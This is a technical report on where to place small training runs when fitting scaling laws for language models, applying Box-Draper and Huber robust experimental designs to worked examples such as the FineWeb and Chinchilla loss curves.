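# Where to place evaluation runs when the form of a scaling law is uncertain: Box-Draper and Huber designs applied to capability extrapolation

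## Scaling laws, evaluation runs and the unknown shape of the curve

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their measured performance, and extend the curve to a much larger model. Three quantities describe the resources. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes during training. C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, C is close to 6ND because training takes about six operations per parameter for every token.

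Performance here usually means loss, the average penalty for a model's predictions of the next token, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text. This loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code or act as assistants. Loss is convenient because, according to *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), it falls predictably as N, D and C grow.

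Developers forecast from small models because they can rarely train a large one twice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave this as their reason for the study in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used the results to choose the size of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest budget at which they had compared models of different sizes was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 200 times smaller. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

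An evaluation run consists of training one model at a chosen N and D and measuring its loss or test score. A design is the whole set of evaluation runs, including the number of repeats at each setting. A ladder is a series of runs of increasing scale.

### Power laws and the Chinchilla form

The simplest scaling law is a pure power law, L = aC^(−k), where L is the loss and a and k are constants estimated from the runs. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − k log C. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line of slope −k, which is easy to extrapolate.

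A pure power law falls to zero as compute grows, but text is never perfectly predictable. A more believable formula is L = E + aC^(−k), where E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. Under this formula, log(L − E) is a straight line in log C, but log L is not. The slope of log L is −k(L − E)/L, which approaches zero as the loss nears E. Straightening the curve requires subtracting E, but no run measures E directly, so it must be estimated together with a and k.

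Hoffmann and colleagues separated the effects of size and data. Their formula, the Chinchilla form, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. The second term, for size, is the extra loss of a model with only N parameters, even if perfectly trained. The third, for data, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the constants from the original fit as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. With these constants, the size term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16 at Chinchilla's scale. Doubling N would reduce the size term by 21%, and doubling D would reduce the data term by 18%.

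These constants are specific to a dataset and training recipe. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), E is 1.84 for FineWeb, a collection of web text, and 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version.

The formula itself is also a choice. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 quantified the trend with a power law. Researchers arrived at the specific form through intuition, earlier results, existing code or the data they had. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an older formula that combines N and D inside one bracket instead of adding separate terms, and their work led to different advice on how to divide compute between N and D.

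### What pilot runs cost and what they decide

Pilot runs, the evaluation runs that precede a large training run, are expensive, though cheaper than the large run itself. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of fitting and checking a scaling law at industrial scale in the millions of dollars.

Companies seldom publish that figure, but their accounts provide an upper limit. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They give 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion, which leaves some $4.5 billion for everything else, including synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Pilot runs account for an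 unknown part of that remainder. The OpenAI total is also uncertain. Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, notes that it rests on documents shown to investors before the year was over. The sums have kept growing, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI in 2025.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows in unusual detail what a company does with such runs. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only some of its parameters: 23.4 billion of 501.3 billion. Before training it, Reflection built a ladder of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters and fitted L = aC^b + c to the standard recipe, with b negative and c as the floor. Engineers then tested every proposed change to the data, architecture or number format on the same ladder. For each result they worked out how much compute the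 standard recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, and divided by the compute actually used:

CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b).

A ratio above 1 counts as a gain. Reflection treated gains under 5% as noise, and accepted a change only if the gain held up across the ladder without harming stability or test results. The formula for CE includes the fitted floor c, so a mistake about the shape of the curve can distort the engineers' decisions about the recipe as well as the forecast for the final model.

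The Marin team published a forecast of this kind before a run of 10^23 FLOP, according to the model card for its *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of an openly released family of models. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute, and the final loss came within 0.2% of it. This is one success, with one recipe and one smooth measure, but it shows that long extrapolation can work.

Training a new model takes far more compute than testing an existing one. Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Measuring its loss on 10 million tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP, which is 6,000 times less. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the model at intermediate stages of training, and can test those with very little extra compute. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas found in *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling*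 (2024) that including checkpoints greatly improved the fit of scaling laws, and that a model's final loss can usually be estimated from about a third of the way through training.

Checkpoints are still a poor substitute for new runs. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each training update, towards the end of a run. A checkpoint taken halfway comes before most of that reduction, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that its loss is higher than that of a model whose learning-rate schedule ended at the same token count. Checkpoints from one run also share a model size and a random seed, so adding more of them gives no information about other sizes and little about how much repeated runs would vary.

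### Two formulas fitted to the same runs

The following calculation is an original illustration; only the constants come from a published fit. Suppose that the FineWeb law in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* is exactly true, with E = 1.8383, A = 216.58, α = 0.2999, B = 4,964.42 and β = 0.4274. Suppose also that a developer always divides compute between N and D so as to minimise loss. The size and data terms then shrink at the same rate, as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the law reduces to a curve in compute alone:

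L = 1.838 + 0.636x^(−0.176), where x = C/10^20.

The developer does not know this. They train three models, at 10^19, 3.2 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, and fit a pure power law by least squares, choosing the constants that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and measured logarithms of the loss. With perfect measurements, the fitted law is L = 2.470x^(−0.0525).

| Compute (FLOP) | True loss | Pure power law | Difference |
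|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 (measured) | 2.792 | 2.788 | −0.1% |
| 3.2 × 10^19 (measured) | 2.617 | 2.624 | +0.3% |
| 10^20 (measured) | 2.474 | 2.470 | −0.1% |
| 10^21 | 2.262 | 2.189 | −3.2% |
| 10^22 | 2.121 | 1.940 | −8.5% |

The two curves are almost the same over the measured range. At a hundred times the largest measured compute, they differ by 0.18, and by about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP the pure power law has fallen below the floor, to values no model can reach.

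Real measurements also contain noise, the variation between runs that differ only in chance details such as the random seed. Its size depends heavily on the setting. Choshen and colleagues compared 485 models from 40 families. They concluded that seed noise limits forecasts to an error of about 4% at best, according to MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*. Marin's 0.2% suggests that forecasts within a single, carefully controlled family can be far more accurate. The example uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.5%, which is enough to hide the discrepancies in the first three rows.

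The effect of measurement noise on a forecast grows with distance from the measured points. For a straight line fitted to n points, the standard deviation of the forecast is σ√(1/n + d²/S), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one measurement, d is the distance from the mean of the measured points to the target, and S is the sum of the points' squared distances from that mean. In steps of 3.2-fold compute, the runs are at −1, 0 and 1 and the target is at 5, so the standard deviation is 3.6σ, or about 0.035 in loss. Prediction error caused by noise is called variance error, and repeating runs reduces it. A hundred runs at each setting would cut it to 0.0035.

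Repeating the runs at the same three settings would not reduce the other 0.18, and would make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate. The 0.18 is bias error, which comes from misspecification, a difference in shape between the fitted formula and the true curve.

Fitting the floor as well removes the bias in this example, because the formula then has the right shape, but three runs must determine three constants. To a first approximation, the error from noise rises from 0.035 to 0.21, so the correct formula gives a slightly worse forecast overall than the wrong one. This approximation understates the problem, because about one time in six, noise would bend the three points so that no formula with a floor passes through them.

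Moving the three runs from their original settings to 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP reduces the total compute by about a fifth and widens the measured range.

| Runs at (FLOP) | Formula fitted | Error from noise at 10^22 | Bias error at 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19, 3.2 × 10^19, 10^20 | Pure power law | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| 10^19, 3.2 × 10^19, 10^20 | Power law with floor | 0.21 | 0 |
| 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 | Pure power law | 0.020 | 0.26 |
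| 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 | Power law with floor | 0.07 | 0 |

With the wider spacing, the formula with a floor has a third of the error it had before. The pure power law's error grows, because the line is fitted to a longer stretch of the curve, so its slope is further from the curve's slope at the top end. The better design therefore depends on whether the formula is right, which the developer doesn't know.

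Something similar happens with real runs, over a shorter distance. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares two formulas fitted to the Chinchilla runs with at most 4 billion parameters and tested on 23 larger ones. A power law's predictions of the larger models' loss were off by 1.34% on average, compared with 0.79% for a formula with squared terms in the logarithms of N and D. Both errors are small, but the largest test model had only about four times as many parameters as the largest model used for fitting.

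### The design question

The reachable region contains the scales at which the developer can afford evaluation runs, and the target region contains the scales for which they want predictions. In the example, the reachable region ends at 10^20 FLOP and the target region is the single point 10^22 FLOP. The developer can't check the forecast at that scale until they have paid for the large model.

In their survey, Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely span. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50 per law, and only 13 of the 51 papers surveyed trained any model above 2 billion parameters. *Spend Less, Fit Better* treats the choice of runs as a design problem, with a limited budget and an expensive target region, but assumes that the true trend follows the chosen formula.

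Statisticians studied where to place runs when that assumption may be false long before anyone trained a language model. In 1959 George Box and Norman Draper looked for the measurement points that minimise the average squared error over the target region, from noise and bias combined, when the fitted formula is too simple. In 1975 Peter Huber instead looked for the points that keep the error smallest under the worst true curve in a stated class. Both began with the simplest case, a straight line fitted to a response that may not be straight.

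## Box and Draper's design for fitting a line to a curved response

In the 1950s, most theory about where to take measurements assumed that the fitted formula was exactly right. Under that assumption, noise was the only source of error and the widest possible design was best, because noise tilts a line less when its points lie far apart. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, objected that this goes against common sense. A simple formula describes a wide region less well than a narrow one, so a very wide design gives a precise estimate of the wrong line. They proposed assuming that the formula is always somewhat wrong.

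Box and Draper had in mind variables such as temperature or the dose of a drug. The applications to training compute below are this report's own calculations.

### Variance error and bias error for a straight line

The variable x is scaled so that the target region runs from −1 to 1. The experimenter makes N runs (N is not the parameter count here) and fits a straight line to the results by least squares. The true response is a quadratic, β₀ + β₁x + βx², so β measures the curvature that the line leaves out. Each measurement has noise with variance σ².

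The design is centred, meaning that x averages zero over the runs. Let c be the average of x², so that √c measures the spread of the runs. If half the runs are at −a and half at a, then √c = a. Box and Draper looked for the design with the smallest J, the integrated mean squared error multiplied by N/σ².

J is the sum of a variance part V and a bias part B. The variance of the fitted line at x is (σ²/N)(1 + x²/c). The average of x² between −1 and 1 is 1/3, so

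V = 1 + 1/(3c).

For B, suppose that there is no noise. If the design is symmetric, the fitted slope is correct, but the curvature raises the whole line by βc, the average of βx² over the runs. The line's error at x is therefore β(c − x²). The average of its square is β²(c² − 2c/3 + 1/5), and rearranging gives

B = α²[(c − 1/3)² + 4/45], where α² = Nβ²/σ².

Here α measures the curvature relative to the noise that remains after N runs. It is not the exponent in the Chinchilla form. An asymmetric design adds a further term, α²m²/(3c²), where m is the average of x³. That term is never negative, so symmetry can only help.

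Widening the design always reduces V, whereas B is smallest at c = 1/3 and grows on either side. The 4/45 term in B is the same for every design, because no straight line can fit a parabola exactly. Making four times as many runs doubles α, so a developer who can make more repeat runs should move them closer to the bias-only positions.

### The best spread

Setting the derivative of J to zero gives α² = 1/[2c²(3c − 1)]. An experimenter who knew α could solve this for c, but α depends on the curvature, which is unknown. Box and Draper therefore assumed that a sensible experimenter would choose a formula and a region for which the bias was no larger than the variance, and perhaps about equal to it. They admitted that this typical case was imprecise, so they also worked out a case in which variance is four times bias.

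The first three columns below give their results. The last two are original calculations from their formulas, and show how far J exceeds its minimum if the experimenter ignores either noise or bias. An experimenter who ignores noise uses √c = 0.58, while one who ignores bias puts half the runs at each end of the target region, where √c = 1.

| Balance of errors | α | Best √c | Excess from ignoring noise | Excess from ignoring bias |
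|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | Unbounded | 100% | 33% |
| Variance four times bias | 1.82 | 0.72 | 12% | 51% |
| Variance and bias equal | 4.49 | 0.62 | 2% | 226% |
| Bias dominant | Unbounded | 0.58 | 0% | 500% |

When variance and bias contribute equally to the error, the best spread is almost the same as the 0.58 that would be best without noise. Even when variance is four times as large as bias, the best spread is much nearer to 0.58 than to the unlimited spread that the variance-only theory recommends. Box and Draper called this result somewhat remarkable and suggested that an experimenter who had to simplify might do "better to ignore sampling variation rather than to ignore bias".

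The formulas give a stronger reason to ignore noise than the typical case does. Ignoring noise means setting c = 1/3, which makes J equal to 2 + 4α²/45. No design can bring J below 1 + 4α²/45, so ignoring noise at most doubles the mean squared error. Ignoring bias can increase the error without limit if the experimenter is free to widen the design indefinitely. Within the target region, runs at the two ends give a lower J than runs at ±0.58 only if α is below about 1.2.

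### Matching the moments of a uniform distribution

The value 1/3 appears in B because it is the average of x² over the target region. Box and Draper proved a more general theorem. Suppose the experimenter fits a polynomial of degree d₁ and the true response is a polynomial of higher degree d₂. The average squared bias is smallest when the design's moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) equal those of a uniform distribution over the target region, up to order d₁ + d₂. This holds for every value of the missing coefficients, so the experimenter need not know how curved the true response is.

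Without noise, least squares finds the polynomial closest to the truth at the design points, but the experimenter wants the one closest to the truth over the whole target region. If the moments match, these are the same polynomial, and the only bias left is what no polynomial of degree d₁ could remove.

When a line is fitted to a quadratic truth, the first three moments of the design must be 0, 1/3 and 0. Two equal groups of runs at ±0.577 satisfy this exactly, as do many other designs. An evenly spread ladder comes close. With one run in the middle of each fifth of the target region, at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, c is 0.32. A five-run ladder that stretches from one end of the region to the other has c = 0.5, which raises the average squared bias by 31%.

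When fitting a parabola to a response that may be cubic, the moments must match up to the fifth order. Placing runs at −0.775, 0 and 0.775 in the ratio 5:8:5 achieves this. If the experimenter knows only that the true response is a polynomial, perhaps of very high degree, the theorem favours spreading the runs evenly over the whole region. Box and Draper doubted that experimenters often know so little, since most real responses are smooth and the low-order terms matter most.

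Box and Draper also extended the result to k variables and a spherical target region, where the average squared value of each variable should be 1/(k + 2). With two variables, such as the logarithms of parameters and tokens, four runs at (±0.5, ±0.5) achieve this, each 0.71 of the region's radius from the centre. However, if the curvatures in different directions cancel out, the fitted intercept has no bias and the best design is again infinitely wide. This can't happen in the Chinchilla form, because loss curves upwards in both log parameters and log tokens.

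### A design that can reveal its own failure

Box and Draper had a further requirement, that the design should give a good chance of detecting a formula that doesn't fit. The usual test compares the residual sum of squares, the total squared distance between the measurements and the fitted line, with the noise. For a symmetric design its expected value is

(N − 2)σ² + Nβ²(m₄ − c²),

where m₄ is the fourth moment, the average of x⁴. The second term contains all the evidence of curvature, so m₄ should be large.

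Two equal groups of runs can't detect curvature. Every run has x² = c, so m₄ = c² and the second term is zero. A straight line can pass through any two group averages, and repeating the runs only measures those averages more precisely. Draper and Pukelsheim (1996), in *An overview of design of experiments*, state the general rule that experiments with only two levels of each variable can't estimate quadratic terms.

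At the other extreme, m₄ is largest for a given c when all but two runs are at the centre and the other two are far out, one on each side. Box and Draper rejected this arrangement because it works well only if the true response is exactly quadratic. If there is a cubic term, minimising bias requires m₄ = 1/5, a fairly small value. They recommended a compromise, with m₄ "not small" but not extreme.

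Three equal groups at −0.71, 0 and 0.71 are one such compromise. They also have c = 1/3, and therefore the same J as two groups at ±0.58. The three-group design can detect curvature without extra runs, though it takes more compute if the outer runs are larger.

### A ladder from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to know the loss at every scale between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Developers can need this even when they plan no larger model. Reflection, for example, uses a baseline curve to test changes to its recipe. On a logarithmic scale, the range is centred on 10^20 and extends two orders of magnitude in each direction, so x = (log₁₀C − 20)/2.

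A spread of 0.58 or 0.62 puts the two groups near 10^18.8 and 10^21.2 FLOP (about 6 × 10^18 and 1.6 × 10^21). If variance is four times bias, the groups move out to 10^18.6 and 10^21.4 FLOP.

The true curve in this example is the FineWeb curve from earlier. Over this range the logarithm of its loss is close to a quadratic in x, with β about 0.0625 and a cubic coefficient about an eighth as large. The table gives the results when a developer makes 12 runs, each with 0.5% noise, and fits a straight line to log loss. The averages are root mean squares over the range.

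| Runs at (FLOP) | Average error from noise | Average bias error | Largest bias error | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 and 10^22, six each | 0.17% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| 10^18.8 and 10^21.2, six each | 0.20% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 8.6 × 10^21 |
| 10^18.6, 10^20 and 10^21.4, four each | 0.20% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 1.1 × 10^22 |

Moving the runs in from the ends reduces the bias error by more than half and the compute by a factor of seven. The three-group design uses about a quarter more compute than the two-group design, but it reveals the curvature. Its expected residual sum of squares is about 115σ², compared with 10σ² if the true relationship were a straight line. With two groups, the expected value is 10σ² in either case.

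Loss changes slowly with compute, so an average bias error of 1.9% in loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute. At 10^20 FLOP, the line from the two-group design predicts a loss of 2.53 when the true value is 2.47. The line reaches 2.47 only at about 1.6 times that compute. Using the line as a baseline would therefore give the standard recipe a compute ratio of about 1.6 against itself, when the correct ratio is 1. Reflection, which did fit a floor, ignored ratios below 1.05.

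Even with the best spread, a straight line is therefore inadequate over four orders of magnitude. Here α is about 43, almost ten times its value in Box and Draper's typical case, so the developer should change the formula. A line becomes reasonable over a narrower target region, because β shrinks with the square of the region's width. Over a single order of magnitude around 10^20, 12 runs give an α of about 2.7 and a best spread of 0.67.

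### Where the assumptions fail

Box and Draper assumed that the truth was a polynomial of known degree. A power law with a floor is not a polynomial in log compute, although a quadratic approximates this one well. A sudden change of slope would not fit the assumption at all. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) assumes less about the truth, giving each distinct setting its own average response with no formula connecting them. Huber's worst-case design does not require a known polynomial degree either.

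Averaging over the target region also hides where the error falls. Papila, Haftka and Watson, in *Pointwise Bias Error Bounds for Response Surface Approximations and Min-Max Bias Design*, fitted a plane to a quadratic surface in two variables over a square. Four runs at ±0.577 in each variable gave the lowest average bias but also the highest possible error, which fell at the edge of the square and exceeded even that from runs at the corners. Minimising the largest error required moving the runs out to ±0.866. With one variable the same reasoning gives ±0.71, because the largest error is then β/2 at both the centre and the ends. A developer who cares most about the top of the range has reason to space the runs somewhat wider than Box and Draper advised.

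J depends on the number of runs, which treats each run as equally expensive. This assumption fits AI training poorly, because a run at 10^21.2 FLOP uses more than 200 times as much compute as one at 10^18.8. Piepel (2009), in *Discussion of “Response Surface Design Evaluation and Comparison”*, criticises variance measures scaled by the number of runs because they combine precision and cost in a fixed proportion, so an experimenter can't easily see how much precision extra runs would add.

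With only two groups of runs, it is easy to account for the extra compute that large runs need. The line passes through both group averages, so the bias is the same however the developer divides the repeats between them. The error from noise depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of small and large runs. For a fixed compute budget, this error is smallest with about 14 small runs for every large one. In the FineWeb example, the developer doesn't need even that much repetition, because one run at each scale would leave an error from noise of 0.5%, compared with a bias error of 1.9%, and would use a sixth of the compute of the 12-run design. A third run in the middle would help more than repeats because it could reveal the curvature.

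With three or more groups, many small runs would pull the line towards the small-scale end of the curve. The developer can counteract this by giving each small run less weight in the fit. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) uses a general form of this approach, with randomly chosen measurement points and a weighted fit whose bias is negligible compared with its variance. Weighting cannot make a straight line match a curve, so the 4/45 remains.

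Box and Draper also assumed that the target region lies wholly inside the reachable region. Their advice to pull the runs inwards still holds when this assumption is modestly violated. If the developer can afford nothing above 10^21 FLOP, placing two groups of runs at 10^19 and 10^21 raises the average bias error only from 1.86% to 1.94%, and each pair of runs costs 30% less. The case for pulling the runs inwards no longer holds if the target lies entirely beyond the largest affordable run.

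### Later versions of the method

Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986), in *Response Surface Methodology*, credit Box and Draper with persuading researchers that serious work on optimal designs had to allow for an inadequate model. Their review also describes several extensions. In 1969 Marvin Karson and colleagues used the fitting, rather than the design, to protect against bias. They replaced least squares with an estimator that minimises average bias, so the experimenter can choose the points for some other purpose. Ten years later Draper and Agnes Herzberg also allowed for outliers, and found that c should be about 10% larger. For the FineWeb ladder, this would move the groups outwards by only about 0.06 orders of magnitude.

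Draper and Guttman (1992), in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, treated the missing coefficients as random, with mean zero and a variance γ times that of the noise. The experimenter then needs to guess only the typical size of the curvature, not its actual value. For k variables, the best c is [2γN(k + 2)]^(−1/3). In cases they considered typical, this put the runs slightly inside the target region, which broadly agrees with the 1959 paper.

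The two methods diverge when the bias is large. As γ grows, Draper and Guttman's c shrinks towards zero instead of settling at 1/3. For one variable, their bias term is γNc², which includes the effect of the missing curvature on the fitted intercept but leaves out the curvature in the response itself, which the line also has to approximate. With γ set to match the FineWeb curve, their formula would put 12 runs at 10^19.6 and 10^20.4 FLOP and raise the average bias error from 1.9% to 2.6%. The original criterion is better for predicting loss across a range.

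*Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025) separates the two errors. The experimenter limits the worst bias and then minimises the variance, or does the reverse. This avoids guessing the ratio of curvature to noise, but the experimenter still has to decide how much bias is tolerable.

### Why few experimenters use it

In *Perspectives on Prediction Variance and Bias*, Piepel (2010) found that most practitioners still judged designs by variance alone, half a century after the 1959 paper. Experimenters didn't routinely use methods that allow for bias, and few software packages included them.

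One obstacle is that the error formula contains the missing coefficients and the noise variance, both unknown before the experiment. A variance criterion leaves out the missing coefficients, and the noise variance multiplies every design's score equally, so designs can be compared without knowing either. The mathematician Jack Kiefer and his colleagues built a large body of theory on such criteria, which led to practical algorithms.

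Mukhopadhyay and Khuri (2008), in *A new graphical approach for comparing response surface designs*, tried to compare designs without knowing the noise variance or the missing coefficients. At each point in the region they calculated one factor that multiplies the noise variance and another that multiplies the squared size of the missing coefficients. Both factors depend only on the design. They plotted the larger of the two at different distances from the centre to show where a design could predict poorly. They applied this to a three-variable experiment with eight runs at the corners of a cube and up to five more at the centre. The centre runs improved predictions near the middle but not near the edge, where the design with five of them was often the worst. Adding centre runs to detect curvature, as Box and Draper recommend, can therefore make predictions near the edge less accurate if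 the outer runs stay where they are.

The obstacle is smaller for scaling laws than it was for a chemist starting on a new process, because a developer with an earlier ladder can get a rough β by fitting a quadratic to log loss and a rough σ from a few repeated small runs. If α is well above 4.49, the developer should consider another formula before running more repeats.

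## Huber's design against the worst deviation from the fitted model

Huber's 1975 design for fitting a straight line does not assume, as Box and Draper's does, that the true response is a polynomial of known degree. The true curve can have any shape whose average squared distance from a line stays below a limit, and the design minimises the error under the worst such curve. Like Box and Draper's design, it places the runs inside the target region, but later statisticians adapted it to extrapolation. The applications to training compute below are original calculations, as are the comparisons derived from published formulas.

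### Which deviations count

As before, x runs from −1 to 1 across the target region, N is the number of runs, and σ² is the variance of the noise in one run. The true response is θ₀ + θ₁x + ψ(x), where ψ is the deviation from the line.

The split between the line and ψ is still ambiguous, because part of the slope could belong to either. *Robustness of Design* (Wiens, 2015) removes this ambiguity by defining the line as the one closest to the true curve in average squared distance over the whole region. The deviation ψ is then orthogonal to the model's terms, meaning that ψ(x) and xψ(x) both average zero. It contains only what no straight line could represent. For example, if the true response is βx², ψ is β(x² − 1/3).

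Huber's class contains every ψ that meets this condition and whose average square is at most η². Here η is the error that would remain even with the best possible line. For the FineWeb curve, η is about 1.9% of the loss over the four orders of magnitude from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and about 0.12% over a single order of magnitude around 10^20.

The average squared error of the fitted line is then at most

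(σ²/N)(V + rW), where r = Nη²/σ².

V is the same variance term as before, 1 + 1/(3c), where c is the average of x² over the runs. W is the worst average squared bias divided by η². The ratio r measures the largest allowed deviation relative to the noise that remains after N runs.

### The worst curve and the best design

To find W, treat the design as a density p(x), which is high where the runs are crowded and low where they are sparse. A deviation moves the fitted line most if it is positive where there are many runs and negative where there are few. The worst ψ is therefore proportional to p(x) − 1/2, since 1/2 is the density of even spacing. Adding the average square of ψ itself gives

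W = 2∫p(x)²dx.

With even spacing, p(x) − 1/2 is zero everywhere, so no deviation in the class can move the fitted line. W is then 1, its smallest possible value. For some other designs, a deviation that tilts the line adds more error than one that raises it. *Jittering and Clustering* (Wiens, 2024) shows that this never happens with Huber's solution.

Huber's method first fixes c, which fixes the variance, and finds the density with the smallest W. It then chooses the best c. The solution is

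p(x) = k × max(0, x² − q),

where k makes the density integrate to 1 and q depends on r. When r is very large, q is a large negative number and the runs are almost evenly spread. As r falls, they move towards the ends. At r = 25/162, or about 0.15, q is zero and the density is 1.5x², with almost nothing near the centre. Below that, a gap opens in the middle. At r = 0.09 the gap runs from −0.35 to 0.35, and at r = 0.01 from −0.77 to 0.77. With no deviation at all, half the runs go to each end. The derivation assumes a symmetric design, and as of 2015 nobody had proved that the best design must be symmetric.

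When r is at least 0.15, p(x) − 1/2 is a multiple of x² − 1/3, so the worst deviation is a parabola. Huber's best c then satisfies r = 2/[45c²(3c − 1)], which is Box and Draper's equation with r = 4α²/45. Allowing deviations of any shape therefore requires the same spread of runs as allowing only a parabola of the same average size. Two groups of runs can satisfy Box and Draper's formula, but they can't reveal curvature. Huber's solution achieves the same spread with runs throughout the region.

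Wiens found in an earlier paper, *Robust designs for approximately linear regression* (1994), that this advantage depends on allowing many shapes of deviation. When the only possible deviations were quadratic and interaction terms, the minimax designs had no power to detect them. Wiens had to require a minimum power for the test, which led to designs with runs at the centre and on a sphere inside the region.

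### Three designs on the same interval

The table compares even spacing, the density 1.5x², and a design with runs only at −1 and 1. The last row shows the lowest value Huber's method can achieve at each r.

| Design | V | W | V + rW at r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 2 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Density 1.5x² | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 2.46 | 3.36 | 10.56 |
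| Two ends only | 1.33 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Huber's best for each r | Varies | Varies | 1.73 | 2.31 | 2.88 | 6.97 |

Even spacing gives a total of 2 + r and the x² density gives 1.56 + 1.8r, so even spacing is better once r exceeds about 0.56. It is also a safe choice when r is unknown. No design on this interval has a total below 1.33 + r, so even spacing is never more than 50% above the minimum, and by r = 1 it is only 4% above.

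With ten runs between 10^19.5 and 10^20.5 FLOP, 0.5% noise and the FineWeb curve, r is 0.54, almost exactly at the crossover. Even spacing and the x² density both have a worst average error of 0.25%, and Huber's best design has 0.24%. Placing the runs at the two ends would give an error of 0.34% if the deviation were the actual parabola, but an unlimited error under the worst deviation in Huber's class.

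Wiens turns the best density into ten runs by putting one at each of ten equally spaced quantiles, the points with 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of the density to their left. For r = 0.5 these are at ±0.20, ±0.49, ±0.68, ±0.83 and ±0.95. Even spacing would put them at ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9. Huber's arrangement uses about 8% more compute than even spacing, because making the large runs larger adds more compute than making the small runs smaller saves, and it lowers the worst mean squared error by about 7%. A developer could get nearly the same improvement by using the extra compute for additional evenly spaced runs.

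Twelve runs over the full range from 10^18 to 10^22 give an r of about 170, and at that value even spacing is practically optimal for fitting a line.

The ratio r grows with N because a loss curve has the same shape however many runs a developer makes. Much of the statistical theory instead lets the allowed deviation shrink as N grows, so that bias and noise stay in proportion and the best design doesn't depend on the number of runs. Wiens called this conclusion "rather counterintuitive". Shrinking the deviation makes sense for choosing between models, since a test with enough data would detect any fixed deviation. For prediction, Wiens noted, a practitioner would tolerate a fixed bias that was small compared with the noise in a single observation. A developer planning a ladder should keep η fixed, which means moving towards even spacing as the number of runs increases.

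### Why any fixed set of runs has an infinite worst case

The infinite value in the table comes from very narrow spikes. Suppose ψ is close to zero everywhere except for a spike of height h and width w at each end of the region. Its average square is about h²w, so the limit η² allows a height of η/√w. A spike of width 0.01 can be 10η high, and one of width 0.0001 can be 100η high. If all the runs are at the two ends, the fitted line rises by the full height of the spikes, although the true curve barely changes elsewhere.

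The same argument applies to any finite number of points, including an evenly spaced ladder. W = 1 is the value for the continuous density, not for a set of ten runs. Huber assumed that the design had a density, and Wiens proved in 1992 that only such designs have a finite worst case on a continuous interval. A developer can't make infinitely many runs, so the criterion, taken literally, rules out every design that anyone could use.

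Other statisticians limited the size of ψ at each point instead of its average square, which rules out tall spikes (Marcus and Sacks, 1976; Pesotchinsky, 1982; Li and Notz, 1982). If the size of ψ can't exceed φ anywhere, it can't displace the line through two groups of runs at the ends by more than φ anywhere in the region. The best designs under this limit usually have only a few points, at the extremes.

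Wiens objects that such designs aren't robust because they leave the interior unexplored. This is a strong objection for a developer who doesn't know whether the loss curve bends. Wiens answers the charge that Huber's class makes every practical design infinitely bad by arguing that it is better to approximate a design that protects against realistic curves than to find "an exact solution in a neighbourhood which is unrealistically sparse".

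Such spikes are unlikely in training loss, which normally changes smoothly with compute. It would be a strange coincidence if the curve jumped at precisely the ten budgets a developer had chosen. A badly tuned learning rate at one model size could cause a local deviation, but not an arbitrarily large one. Limiting how sharply ψ can vary seems closer to what developers believe. Rong-Xian Yue and Fred Hickernell did something similar in 1999, using a class of smooth functions. Wiens found it difficult to judge how broad that class was, but thought the approach was promising because the runs in their examples covered the whole region.

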